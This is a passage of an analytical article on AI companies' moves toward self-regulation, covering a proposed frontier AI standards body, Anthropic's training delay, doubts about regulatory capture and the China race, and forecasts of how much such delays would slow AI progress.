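Google DeepMind started the discussion of a common standards body. In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees brokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before Amodei's first essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

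By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly moved from seeking federal oversight to planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

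That would leave out much of what gives FINRA its power. Brokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI developer could presumably refuse to join a private standards body and keep selling its models. The body's founders would resemble employers who had agreed on a wage before the government extended it to other employers.

Leading developers already share safety research and practices through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as well as the three companies planning the new body. The Forum's role in the new body remains unclear. It could help spread common standards to Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but a trade association is badly placed to punish members it depends on. A standards body that the largest developers set up for themselves could have the same difficulty.

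Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. She said they also need measurement standards, a way to report failed tests, and rules that require companies to fix the flaws.

### Three reasons for doubt

#### Protection from competitors

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. That week, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven weeks later.

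Both companies therefore did some of what Sacks demanded, but they could still gain from the rules they support, because embedded evaluators and repeated risk assessments would take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted only protection from competition would have little reason to take either position. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, proposes judging companies by their lobbying, since technology firms have often called for one thing in public and paid lobbyists to oppose it.

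Amodei says a "race to the top" on safety works better for a leading company but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic thus encourages its rivals to race on capabilities as well as safety, and that even its best practices are far from good enough. If he is right, rivals could match everything Anthropic does and still be unsafe.

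#### China

Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei accepts part of this argument. He says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers will pull ahead.

If the American companies were six months ahead and cut their speed in half while the Chinese companies continued at full speed, the American lead would last twelve months. The Americans would make six months' worth of progress in that time, which would give them six extra months for safety work. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead, and hopes for an agreement with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Musk wants three or four leading Chinese companies to join American ones in testing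 each other's models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

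#### The size of the delay

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of a six-week delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the model it starts training in January will presumably use better methods than it would have in November.

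| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also median estimates from the AI Futures Project, and all are very uncertain. They assume that the waiting period applies the whole time AI is taking over its own development, which a short experiment at one company does not guarantee. The waits have a larger effect than the training delay because they recur with each new model. Lifland would still make them longer, and would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He also sees value in Anthropic practising the method now.

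The small estimate weakens the objection about China as well, since a delay of three days uses up hardly any of the American lead. It also means that OpenAI or Google would give up fairly little by postponing a training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. Such a match would therefore be little evidence of whether the companies would match a delay of a year.

### The calls to slow down as a pattern

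Different companies moved first on different terms. Anthropic was the first to commit to embedded evaluators, OpenAI led on pausing training and publishing its loss, and Google DeepMind led on the standards body. The lead also varied by term in the 2023 car talks, but there the union pressed each company to match the others. The White House may come to play a role like the union's. Altman says the labs agreed under the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards and best practices, and Amodei says the steps advocated in the accord are similar to his own.

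Where rivals matched each other, they did so quickly, taking about two months for the evaluators and twelve days for the loss figures, but their terms differ. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before its assessors publish them, and the two companies' training delays had no common length or condition for ending. Only Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait, and no shared rule defines which models "advance the frontier" and so trigger it.

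A developer that ignores the calls to slow down has lost nothing obvious so far. Sacks's challenge and similar criticism are embarrassing but do not stop sales. The FRONTIER Act could add a legal penalty if it passes. Compliance may become easier to check than under the earlier safety frameworks, because evaluators inside a company should be able to see when it starts training a model and what it uses the model for. Outsiders will still depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

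By 5 December, rivals had had only five days to respond to the measures of 30 November, which is too little time to judge whether they would follow. The first real evidence should come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training. If it extends the delay, its rivals will face a harder choice than they have so far.
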